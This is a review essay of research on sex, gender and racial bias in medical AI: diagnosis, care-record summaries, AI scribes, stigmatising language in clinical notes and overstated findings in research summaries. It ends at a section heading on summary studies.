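A model that avoids assumptions about a patient's sex may still respond to it. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They ran each case ten times on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model.

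When the cases omitted the patient's sex and the models had to choose one, GPT-4o mini chose female 70% of the time and Gemini 36%. All four models chose female for every psychiatry patient and male for every cardiology patient. These specialty results probably rest on only one or two cases each, since the 50 cases covered 44 specialties. When the models could abstain, GPT-4o mini did so every time, Claude in 84% of runs, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%.

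In a separate experiment, the researchers stated the patient's sex and asked the models for the five most likely diagnoses. The male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that letting models abstain reduces explicit labels but does not remove the differences in diagnosis. But the models had no option to abstain in the diagnosis experiment, so it could not show whether abstaining would have reduced those differences.

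Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The researchers combined ten runs for each list but did not report how much two lists for the same sex would differ. They measured overlap as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.50 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, which suggests that random variation accounts for part of the difference between the lists.

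### Whether stated reasoning reveals the cue

A clinician might hope to detect a cue's influence by reading a model's reasoning. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's reasoning on versions of medical questions that referred to the patient as "he", "she" or "they". The researchers started with 2,000 questions and removed one important clinical detail at a time, which gave about 23,000 versions for each pronoun. Software then scored how similar in meaning the reasoning was across pronouns, with scores near 1 indicating close agreement. Average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.86, and about one pair in twenty scored below roughly 0.73.

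For each comparison, the researchers read 200 pairs from around that low point. In some pairs, the reasoning stressed a different symptom or ordered the steps differently. In others, it added or omitted a test or treatment, or changed only in tone. These differences occurred even when the final diagnosis stayed the same.

Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how much GPT-4.1's reasoning varies when it answers the same version twice, so they can't attribute all of these differences to the pronouns. They also did not check whether the reasoning ever gave the patient's sex as a reason. If the explanation for the "she" version stresses fatigue and the one for the "he" version stresses chest pain, each can read as a sound clinical argument, and a clinician who reads only one sees no sign that the pronoun mattered.

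A model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, so the explanation may leave out factors that affected the answer. Researchers could test this directly by finding cases where changing the pronoun reliably changes the answer, then counting how often the explanation mentions the patient's sex. Asking the model to check its own work may not help. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own responses, it largely failed to detect the bias.

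## Missing needs and softer wording in clinical summaries

When a language model summarises a care record, the person's sex can affect which facts the summary includes and how it words them. Inclusion bias occurs when summaries for different groups differ in which facts or topics they mention. For example, Mr Davies's summary might mention his trouble with washing, while Mrs Davies's omits hers. Linguistic bias occurs when summaries word the same fact differently for different groups, such as saying that he "cannot wash himself" but she "would benefit from some help with washing".

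In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) looked for missing needs and softer wording in summaries of real care records. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's health than women's and described men's needs more directly. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on the study's main measures.

### Swapping the sex in 617 care records

The records came from a London local authority and dated from 2010 to 2020. When social workers there assess an older person, they write a "pen portrait", a short description of the person's needs. Rickman started with the records of 3,046 people and kept portraits of 200 to 500 words, excluding any that mentioned domestic violence or a sex-specific condition, such as a past mastectomy, because changing the pronouns in those would not produce a comparable person.

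Llama 3 first copied each portrait, correcting the spelling and punctuation, and then changed the sex throughout the copy, so that "Mrs Smith" in "her one-bedroom flat" became "Mr Smith" in "his". Software split both versions into sentences and counted the words in each, ignoring gendered words such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded every pair whose counts did not match. Of the 617 pairs left, 361 were originally about women and 256 about men. Their average age was 82.5.

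Four models then summarised both versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 and Gemma were released in 2024. Meta's BART and Google's T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Each model produced 3,702 summaries about men and 3,702 about women.

### Health needs that Gemma omitted or softened

Rickman listed words on four themes and counted how often each model used them. Both versions of a record contained these words equally often, so any difference in the counts had to come from the summarising.

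| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language ("dirty", "rude") | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used more words about physical health (4.7%), mental health (8.1%) and appearance (9.9%) for men than for women. All three gaps were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. On average, Gemma's gap in physical health amounts to one extra word in every five or six summaries. The significance test probably overstated the certainty, because it treated each word as separate evidence even though words about one illness tend to occur together. Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 synthetic case notes, which is the best support for the result.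 Language models had written these notes so that other researchers could repeat the study without access to private records.

Individual summaries can differ greatly even when the average difference is small. In one pair, Gemma recorded that a man had been treated in hospital for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". For an otherwise identical woman, it recorded a fall and "subsequent health complications". Another pair described the same 84-year-old living alone, once as a man and once as a woman. The man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's summary included the sentence "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

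Rickman also compared individual words, counting a difference only if it passed two statistical tests, because thousands of comparisons will produce some gaps by chance. Gemma's summaries had 34 words whose frequency differed by sex, BART's had 21, T5's had two and Llama 3's had none. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times and 105, and "disabled" 18 times and once. It used "despite" more for women, often to explain how well they were managing. It also used "able" and "happy" more for men, so it was more direct about men in positive terms as well as negative ones.

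The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where a man's would begin "Mr Smith has care needs". The longer opening adds no information about her and, in a summary limited to 50 tokens, takes up space that could have held a diagnosis. Some of Gemma's inclusion bias may therefore be a side effect of its wording, though Rickman did not test that explanation.

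The gap in diagnoses is better explained by Gemma omitting women's illnesses than by it inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched the records and all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across the four models, 11 of them in women's summaries. The search did not cover descriptions such as "complex" or "independent". For those, comparing a pair of summaries shows that they differ, but not which is closer to the record. Gemma may have exaggerated some men's needs as well as understating women's, and either error puts women at a disadvantage if men and women compete for the same care budget.

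The older models' summaries for men and women differed mainly in which facts they included, and not always to women's disadvantage. In one pair, BART reported that a man had made new friends and enjoyed singing, but that a woman with otherwise identical notes needed support with "all her basic care needs". In another, it said a woman was making "unwise decisions" about her care but left this out for the man. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. That gap is too small to rule out chance, but Rickman points out that a single such sentence could affect how a care worker treats the woman it describes.

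The versions of Gemma and Llama 3 in the study were small even for 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with the leading models of late 2026, although Rickman's code and synthetic notes are public. Evidence about models of the same generation already conflicts. Rickman cites one comparison that also found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma, and another that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content. So a care provider can't infer much about a current model from either result.

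The records were also short. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect a different result with longer ones, but a model has to omit more of a longer record, so a bias in what it selects could have a larger effect.

### A biased tool for measuring bias

Rickman also measured the tone of the summaries with sentiment tools, which are programs that score how positive or negative a text is. Rickman first tested three of them on the original pairs of records. The two versions of a record describe the same needs, so they should receive the same score. One tool, based on a small model called DistilBERT, scored them differently. Its effect sizes (a measure of how far apart two sets of scores are) were 0.33 and 0.39, compared with less than 0.02 for the other two tools, according to the appendix of Rickman's working paper. Rickman dropped this tool, which could have indicated bias even in a model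 whose summaries for men and women differed only in their pronouns.

The remaining tools were SiEBERT, trained on text such as reviews and social media posts, and Regard, meant to detect prejudice towards groups. Their scores for the summaries correlated at only 0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative. Their scores also leaned in opposite directions on whether BART was more positive about men or women.

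Regard and SiEBERT both scored Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, by 0.007 on Regard's scale from 0 to 1 and by 0.042 on SiEBERT's. The two tools are very different, so their agreement is some evidence of a real difference in tone. But a positive tone is not necessarily good for the person. "Unable to climb the stairs" sounds negative, but in a care record it may be the reason someone gets help. Part of the gap may also come from bland openings such as "The text describes", which a sentiment tool could score as more positive than a plain statement of illness. Without the counts of words and themes, a reader might have concluded from these scores that Gemma treats women better.

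### AI scribes, noise and accents

An AI scribe works from sound, so some patients may get a worse note because the software recognizes their speech less accurately. The US Veterans Health Administration compared AI scribes with human clinicians in a study led by Ashok Reddy. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a clinician or an AI tool had written each note, scored the notes on ten qualities, for a maximum of 50 points.

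The human notes scored higher in every case, as the figures in *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) show:

| Visit | Recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | No added difficulty | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
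| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The two visits with accents had the smallest gaps, and neither gap was statistically significant. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that the scribes handle accents well, because the recordings differed in illness and conversation as well as sound. A pharmacy consultation, for example, may be easier to write up than a visit about heart failure. Isolating the effect of an accent would require recording the same script with and without one.

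The AI notes scored 0.7 points lower than the human notes on the five-point scale for "free from bias", one of the ten qualities. The difference was statistically significant, but it measures how biased the notes looked, not a gap between groups of patients.

The overall gap may also be smaller in a clinic, because the human note-takers were not under the pressures of a normal day and the raters saw the AI scribes' drafts before any clinician had edited them. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored slightly higher than clinicians' own (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40), but the comparison covered only 18 pairs. Neither study compared quality across groups of real patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs is working to bring the technology to all its facilities in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How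 the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026).

### When the interpreter makes a mistake

More than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English, and many of them see a doctor through an interpreter. An AI scribe then has to follow at least three speakers and two languages. Even in English, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that multiple speakers affected the quality of transcripts and notes.

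In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how AI scribes handle interpreter errors. They scripted five visits in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreter errors: nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions. Medical students acted out the visits, and in August 2025 the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Vendor A's product explicitly supported Spanish, and vendor B's ran on GPT-4o.

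Vendor A's notes repeated 11 of the 20 interpreting errors and vendor B's repeated 12. Most of these were errors in interpreting the patient. Vendor A repeated eight of the ten patient errors and three of the ten clinician errors. Vendor B repeated all ten patient errors and two clinician errors. In one case, a parent said in Spanish that a child coughed at night and wheezed, but the interpreter mentioned only the cough. Vendor B's note omitted the wheeze. Vendor A's included it, so its software must have picked up the Spanish.

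In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes stated that the patient had denied black stools, although no one had asked about them in a language the patient understood. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a repeated error. Under a stricter definition that excludes such cases, the totals fall to nine and 11.

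Some errors that did not reach the note could still be dangerous. One interpreter told a patient to take two painkiller tablets every four hours, when the clinician had said every six. A patient who followed the interpreter would take 50% more each day. Both notes gave the clinician's instruction, so the next doctor could not learn of the error from them.

The percentages are rough because the study used only 20 scripted errors and two products. It also had no human comparison, and an English-speaking doctor writing her own note would have repeated many of the same mistakes, so the study doesn't establish that scribes make interpreted visits less safe. It shows that patients who need an interpreter face a source of error that other patients don't, and that a scribe can record a patient's own words and still base the note on the interpreter's version.

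### Whether documentation is a special case

Armitage (2025), in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, argues that bias found in other medical AI does not carry over to clinical documentation. He was answering an ethics article by Sun, Miller and Hull. Its examples of bias included less accurate pulse oximeter readings on darker skin and exaggerated stereotypes about which groups get which illnesses, but none involved summarising. Armitage says a documentation tool only condenses what a clinician wrote or what a clinician and patient said, so any bias in the result must already have been in that material. He adds that the clinician who reviews and approves the document can deal with remaining problems of emphasis or nuance.

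Armitage is right that findings from other tasks are weak evidence about summaries. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias found it. One of them found that GPT-3.5's recommendation letters described men more often than women as assertive and independent. But a model has much more freedom when writing a recommendation letter than when summarising a fixed record. Llama 3's results also partly support him, because they suggest that a model can summarise care records without adding measurable gender bias.

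The two versions of each record described the same needs, but what Gemma's summaries kept and how they phrased it depended on the person's sex. Bias can therefore arise during summarization, even when it doesn't come from the source.

The interpreter study is more mixed. The recording contained the interpreter's mistake, as Armitage would expect, but also the patient's correct statement in Spanish. Vendor B's note left out the wheeze, repeating the interpreter's mistake even though the patient's statement would have corrected it.

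Clinician review is the stronger half of Armitage's argument, at least when the reviewer conducted the visit and understood everything the patient said. A doctor who speaks no Spanish can't add a missing wheeze to the note if she didn't understand the patient's description of it. Someone reading a summary of old records may not know the case at all. Armitage suggests that clinicians can check a summary against its source, but a thorough check would take most of the time the summary was meant to save.

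He also dismisses one of the article's concerns partly because it was based on models that developers have since replaced. The same objection could be made about Gemma, but a newer model may be better or worse at this task, and its release date alone is not enough to tell which.

### From a softer summary to less care

A softer summary could delay or reduce Mrs Smith's care. A care manager deciding whom to visit first may put Mr Smith, with his "complex medical history", ahead of her. The social worker who eventually visits her has read the same summary and may recommend fewer hours of help.

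Researchers have measured only the first step in this sequence. Rickman showed that Gemma wrote different summaries for identical needs, but did not test whether readers judged those needs differently or whether anyone's care changed. Editing could remove the difference before it affects care. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who studies AI scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that enters the patient's chart. An in-person visit may also correct a false impression, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect that to remove the effect entirely.

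Each step could weaken the effect without eliminating it. If a model understated the needs of 10% of women, managers relied on the summary alone half the time, and home visits corrected four out of five of the resulting mistakes, then 1% of women would get less care than they should, or 20 people in an authority that looks after 2,000 women. These figures are invented, and no one has the data to replace them with real ones.

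An experiment could test whether differences between summaries affect care recommendations. Researchers could take Gemma's summaries of Mr and Mrs Smith, change the names and pronouns so that both describe a woman, and give each to a random half of a group of social workers. If those who read the summary originally written about Mr Smith recommended more hours of care, the cause would be the wording and choice of facts, because every reader would believe the person was a woman.

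## Stigmatising and doubting language in clinical notes

Stigmatising language is wording that blames, doubts or demeans a patient, such as "refused" or "poor historian". Clinicians used it long before AI scribes existed, and they doubted Black patients in writing more often than white ones. When researchers in California compared AI drafts with the notes clinicians signed, the signed notes contained more terms from a list of stigmatising language, although many of those terms were probably harmless in context. Stigmatising language can also change the treatment a model recommends.

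### Doubt, blame and plain clinical terms

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, divide stigmatising language into three types. Doubt questions whether the patient's account is true, blame puts a poor outcome down to the patient's failings, and maligning language insults or stereotypes the patient. They pair each example with a neutral version:

| Type | Stigmatising | Neutral |
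|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Maligning | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" |

A note can record an unwelcome fact without stigmatising the patient. "Missed three appointments", for example, says what happened without implying why. Many harsh-sounding terms are ordinary clinical vocabulary, such as "heart failure", or "uncontrolled" for blood pressure above its target. "Denies chest pain" usually means only that the doctor asked about chest pain and the patient said no.

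Clinicians use hedges, such as "likely viral" or "cannot rule out a fracture", to show the next reader how certain a conclusion is. "Possible asthma" expresses doubt about a diagnosis, while "claims to be short of breath" expresses doubt about the patient. A few words, such as "apparently", can express either. "Apparently allergic to penicillin" may mean that nobody has tested for the allergy, or that the doctor doesn't believe the patient has it.

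### How often clinicians undermine a patient's credibility

*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline. It covers 13,065,081 notes that some 12,000 clinicians in one US health system wrote between 2016 and 2023. The researchers looked for words that question a patient's sincerity, such as "claims", "insists" and "drug-seeking", and for phrases that question the patient's competence to give an account, such as "poor historian".

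Even these words cast doubt only in some contexts. "Insists" casts doubt on the patient in "He insists he has stopped drinking", but not in "He insists on being seen by a cardiologist". The researchers therefore trained ClinicalBERT, the older model that Soetan later audited, to tell such uses apart. Its overall accuracy was 92%.

Only 0.82% of the notes undermined the patient's credibility, and 0.26% supported it with phrases such as "good historian". Before any adjustment, undermining language appeared in about 11 of every 1,000 notes about Black patients and 7 of every 1,000 about white patients. Beach and colleagues then adjusted for differences that included age, insurance, hospital department, substance use disorder and severe mental illness. The table gives the odds of each kind of language relative to notes about white patients, for whom the figure is 1:

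| Patients | Any undermining language | Doubts sincerity | Doubts competence | Supports credibility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The 29% higher odds for Black patients amount to roughly two extra notes per 1,000. The one exception was "drug-seeking" and similar terms, which clinicians used less often for Black patients than for others. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid those terms because they recognise the stereotype.

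The records can't show whether any particular doubt was justified, and Beach and colleagues don't accuse individual clinicians of bias. Doctors may call some patients "poor historians" when they themselves took a poor history. If so, part of the gap reflects worse communication with Black patients, and the term still attributes the fault to the patient. The researchers suggest replacing it with "patient unable to provide a complete history".

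A broader list of terms produces a much higher prevalence but a similar racial gap. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, searched 54,936 hospital admission notes for 13 terms and found at least one in 71.0% of them. The list included "denies" and "reports", which each appeared in about 42% of notes, and "claims", which appeared in 0.27%. The adjusted odds of finding any listed term were 21% higher for Black patients than for white patients. Whether prevalence is 0.82% or 71% therefore depends mainly on which words the researchers chose. The comparison between groups is more informative because the same list applies to everyone.

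### What clinicians change in an AI draft

The University of California, Irvine tried two commercial AI scribes in its outpatient clinics between late 2023 and mid-2025. The scribes drafted up to four sections of a note, such as the history and the plan, and clinicians edited them before signing. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 draft sections and their final versions for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatising.

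At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians removed 4,014 mentions and added 7,253, which raised the total by 16%, from 19,877 to 23,116. The final sections were only 2% longer on average, so extra length explains little of the rise.

Editing added at least one listed term to 4,074 sections that had none and removed all listed terms from 2,371 others. If the two changes were equally likely, each would have occurred in about 3,220 sections, and a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. But the study excluded 32,034 pairs of draft and final sections in which the final section was empty. If clinicians deleted some of those drafts because of their wording, the count of removals is too low.

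### One word supplies a third of the count

"Control" accounts for 6,935 of the 19,877 mentions in the drafts, or 35%. Most of these probably refer to something like blood pressure control or birth control. "Failure", with 1,507 mentions, may refer to heart failure. The list also includes "non-alcoholic", which normally appears in the name of a liver disease. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting terms does not capture their context.

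The problem also affects the edits. The table shows some of the terms clinicians removed or added most often. For terms outside the published top 30, only an upper limit is available.

| Term | Removed | Added |
|---|---:|---:|
| control | 1,101 | 831 |
| failure | 196 | 444 |
| states | 67 | 1,176 |
| apparently | 8 or fewer | 853 |
| refused | 12 | 109 |
| morbid obesity | 10 | 100 |
| demanding | 25 | 11 or fewer |
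| unpleasant | 20 | 11 or fewer |

"States" and "apparently" account for about 60% of the net increase of 3,239 mentions. A doctor who changes "the patient says" to "the patient states" isn't insulting the patient, so the headline result is much weaker than it looks. Some of it remains, though, because clinicians added "refused" nine times as often as they removed it and added "poor historian" 11 times. They also removed some harsh descriptions of patients' behaviour, such as "drunk" and "demanding".

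Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, measured how often a listed word is a false alarm. Clinicians read 1,015 passages from maternity notes in New York and 275 from discharge notes in Boston, each containing a word from a 55-term list. They judged 54% of the New York passages and 60% of the Boston ones neutral. Only 19% and 27% of all passages, respectively, were stigmatising, and some of the others praised the patient. "Difficult" was neutral in "difficult extraction", which described a delivery, but stigmatising in "difficult historian". The Irvine list was different, so we can't use these percentages to correct its totals.

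A word list can also miss stigma expressed in ordinary words. One of Huang and colleagues' test notes mentions that a patient's girlfriend is "lying on the bed with shoes on". The detail makes the couple look bad and has no bearing on the patient's pain.

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, tested a keyword search for stigmatising language about addiction. Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect search, was 0.68 overall and 0.34 on notes where the meaning of a listed term depended on context, as in a "junky" cough. Language models can do better, but some flag far too many harmless notes. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) reports that one model caught 94% of stigmatising notes but also wrongly flagged 53% of the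 others.

### Clinicians also add uncertainty

The Irvine team studied hedging in 62,811 pairs of sections from the same trial of AI scribes (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, 2026). In the passages they rewrote, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. They often changed "likely" to "possibly". Rewriting made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain.

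Much of the increase came from longer text. Rewriting lengthened the average section from 3.8 words to 5.45, while the rate of hedges rose only from about 29 to 30 per 1,000 words. The list of hedges also included "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. Still, the swaps from "likely" to "possibly" do change the meaning.

These edits may improve a note. If a doctor says during the visit that a cough might be pneumonia but the draft records it as definite, adding "possible" corrects an error. In earlier interviews, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine", partly for legal protection. Extra hedging would be a bias only if clinicians added it more for some patients than for others with equally clear symptoms.

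### Whether editing removes the bias

Armitage defends AI documentation on the assumption that the clinician who reviews a draft can correct its emphasis and nuance. The Irvine results show that review can also introduce stigmatising wording. In 77% of the draft sections that contained listed terms, clinicians removed none of them. Many of those terms needed no correction, and clinicians may have left some in because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

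A clinician may know from an earlier visit that the patient stopped a medicine, information the scribe lacks. She also writes her own judgement into the plan. Nearly all the added terms were in the history or the assessment and plan, where such judgements belong. A scribe that records only the conversation may produce a more neutral draft simply because the doctor doesn't call a patient a "poor historian" to his face.

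The study can't show whether scribes make signed notes better or worse, because it had no comparison with notes written without them. Suppose a clinician working alone would have used ten stigmatising terms, but adds only four when she starts from a neutral draft. All the stigmatising terms in the final note would then come from her edits, even though using the scribe reduced their number. Ekstrom leaves open whether scribes amplify, reduce or shift the patterns already present in human notes.

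The two Irvine studies also don't compare patients by race, sex, age or insurance, so they can't show a disparity. Prevalence alone could be misleading. If clinicians added "refused" equally often for everyone, the notes would become harsher without any difference between groups. If clinicians removed it from 100 white patients' notes and added it to 100 Black patients' notes, the total would stay the same but the disparity would grow. The stigma study also combined both vendors and all specialties, so one product or department could account for much of the change.

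### How stigmatising notes change a model's advice

Stigmatising language in a note can affect the next model that reads it, as in the emergency triage audit described earlier. Huang and colleagues tested this effect more systematically on nine models released between April 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

They wrote four neutral notes, each about a patient with a different condition: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatising versions, seven of each type. They made 128 copies of every version, varying the patient's name, age, gender and, for most conditions, race. Each model chose one of four treatment plans.

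The least intensive plan scored 0, two intermediate plans scored 50, and the fullest plan scored 100. For sickle cell pain, the choices ran from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a high dose of the opioid hydromorphone. The effect of the wording is

change = average score with the stigmatising note − average score with the neutral note

Suppose a model chose the high dose for all 128 neutral copies but an intermediate dose for 32 of the stigmatising ones. Its average would fall from 100 to 87.5, a change of −12.5.

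All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence produced a significant shift, and the effect grew with the number of sentences. Doubting language lowered treatment scores most. The drop was largest for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm, and smallest for sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were the most affected, and GLM-5 the least.

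The models also answered a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes, with items such as how much they respected the patient and how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort. Stigmatising wording made the answers more negative for every model and condition. These answers are only generated text, but they indicate the tone a model might take in a letter or summary.

Huang and colleagues also compared effect sizes, using Cramér's V for treatment choices and eta squared for attitudes. Both measure how strongly the answers depend on a given factor. The wording of the note had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race. The gap partly reflects the study's design, because as many as 21 passages were rewritten but only a few details about the patient were changed.

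### Changed facts and weak fixes

The paired notes differ in some of their facts, although Huang and colleagues say that only the subjective framing differs. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "sometimes" needs extra oxycodone, while in the stigmatising one he "frequently overuses" it and runs out early. The stigmatising note also describes him swearing at a nurse and omits his trouble getting to an appointment. A careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading that a patient often runs out of opioids early, so part of the measured shift may be a response to different information.

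The results for doubt are harder to dismiss. Changing "still has 10/10 pain" to "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" leaves the reported pain score the same, yet doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Another limitation of the scale is that more treatment gets a higher score, although an MRI and a surgical referral aren't always the best care for a sore knee. Even so, the doctor's wording shouldn't determine which of two patients with the same knee problem gets a scan.

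For each condition, the researchers tried two fixes on the model that had shown the most bias. Having the model reason at length before answering reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the benefit shrank as the amount of stigmatising language increased. For cirrhosis, which was tested on Gemini, the benefit nearly vanished at the highest amount. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than extended reasoning, and neither method improved the attitude scores much.

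Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language that still influences them. The rewriting instructions, which required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing, suggest a further explanation. A model that reads "uncooperative with the physical exam" can soften the phrase, but it can't add that pain made the examination difficult, because the stigmatising note still describes severe pain but no longer gives it as the reason. Prompts can make a model's own answers less stigmatising, as Mass General Brigham reports, but they can't recover a reason the clinician left out.

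### From one phrase to a later decision

Imagine that a patient with sickle cell disease tells his doctor he would rather not have a transfusion this month, because he can't get time off work. The scribe drafts "declined transfusion", and the doctor changes it to "refused". A year later, a model summarises his record as "history of refusing treatment". An emergency doctor reads the summary, or a second model uses it to suggest a dose of painkiller. Researchers have measured some of these steps:

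| Step | Evidence on stigmatising language |
|---|---|
| Visit to AI draft | Not measured. Zhou and colleagues did not trace terms back to the recordings. |
| AI draft to signed note | Measured in real notes, but only with a word list. |
| Signed note to later summary | Not measured. |
| Written record to a model's advice | Measured by Huang and colleagues, in invented cases. |
| Written record to a clinician's decision | Measured in earlier experiments on clinicians, which Huang and colleagues cite. |
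| Decision to the patient's health | Indirect evidence from human care. |

The most important gap in the evidence for this chain is how summaries handle such language. Sethi and colleagues warn that AI-generated summaries may perpetuate harmful language, but they tested only whether it can be detected. A summary could drop "refused", which would protect the patient. It could also keep the word but omit the patient's reason, which takes up more space. Researchers could test this by adding known phrases to a set of records and counting how many appear in the summaries, with and without their explanations.

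The evidence on how stigmatising language relates to patients' health comes from care by human clinicians. *Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) compared hospital patients just above and just below the official cutoff for obesity, whose health is nearly the same. Those just above it received less diagnostic effort and were more likely to die. The clinicians who used stigmatising language most also used more of it for patients just above the cutoff, and the difference in deaths was among these clinicians' patients. Their wording may have influenced colleagues who read the notes, or it may only reflect an attitude that had already affected how these clinicians treated patients.

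## Overstated findings and skewed citations in research writing

When language models summarise research, they often state findings more broadly than the study supports. When they suggest references, they favour highly cited papers, and some also choose differently depending on whether the authors' names are male or female. Readers can catch an overstated finding by checking the paper, but a skewed reference list is harder to spot because every paper on it may be genuine and relevant.

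### From a trial result to a general claim

Overgeneralisation means stating a research finding more broadly than the study supports. Suppose the first line below comes from a paper and the second from a summary of it:

> Among the 400 adults under 60 in this trial, the drug reduced migraines.  
> The drug reduces migraines.

The first sentence reports what happened to 400 people, while the second seems to cover everyone with migraines, including an 80-year-old who couldn't have joined the trial. The drug may well help her, but this trial gives no direct evidence that it does.

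"The drug reduces migraines" is a generic, a claim about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "most". Generics are ambiguous. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could mean that some, many or nearly all people do.

Scientists and lay readers resolve this ambiguity differently, as Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found in *Generics in science communication*. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, to rate 18 real research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's:

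| Group | How broadly the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. The models' ratings were higher still. When asked how best to report a single significant result, 6% of the human participants chose the generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of runs. DeepSeek, like most of the participants, usually chose "this study suggests".

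These ratings don't show what a model will write when it summarises a paper. A high rating may also be reasonable. *Generics in science communication* reports that DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. But someone who asks for a summary of one trial needs to know what that trial found.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

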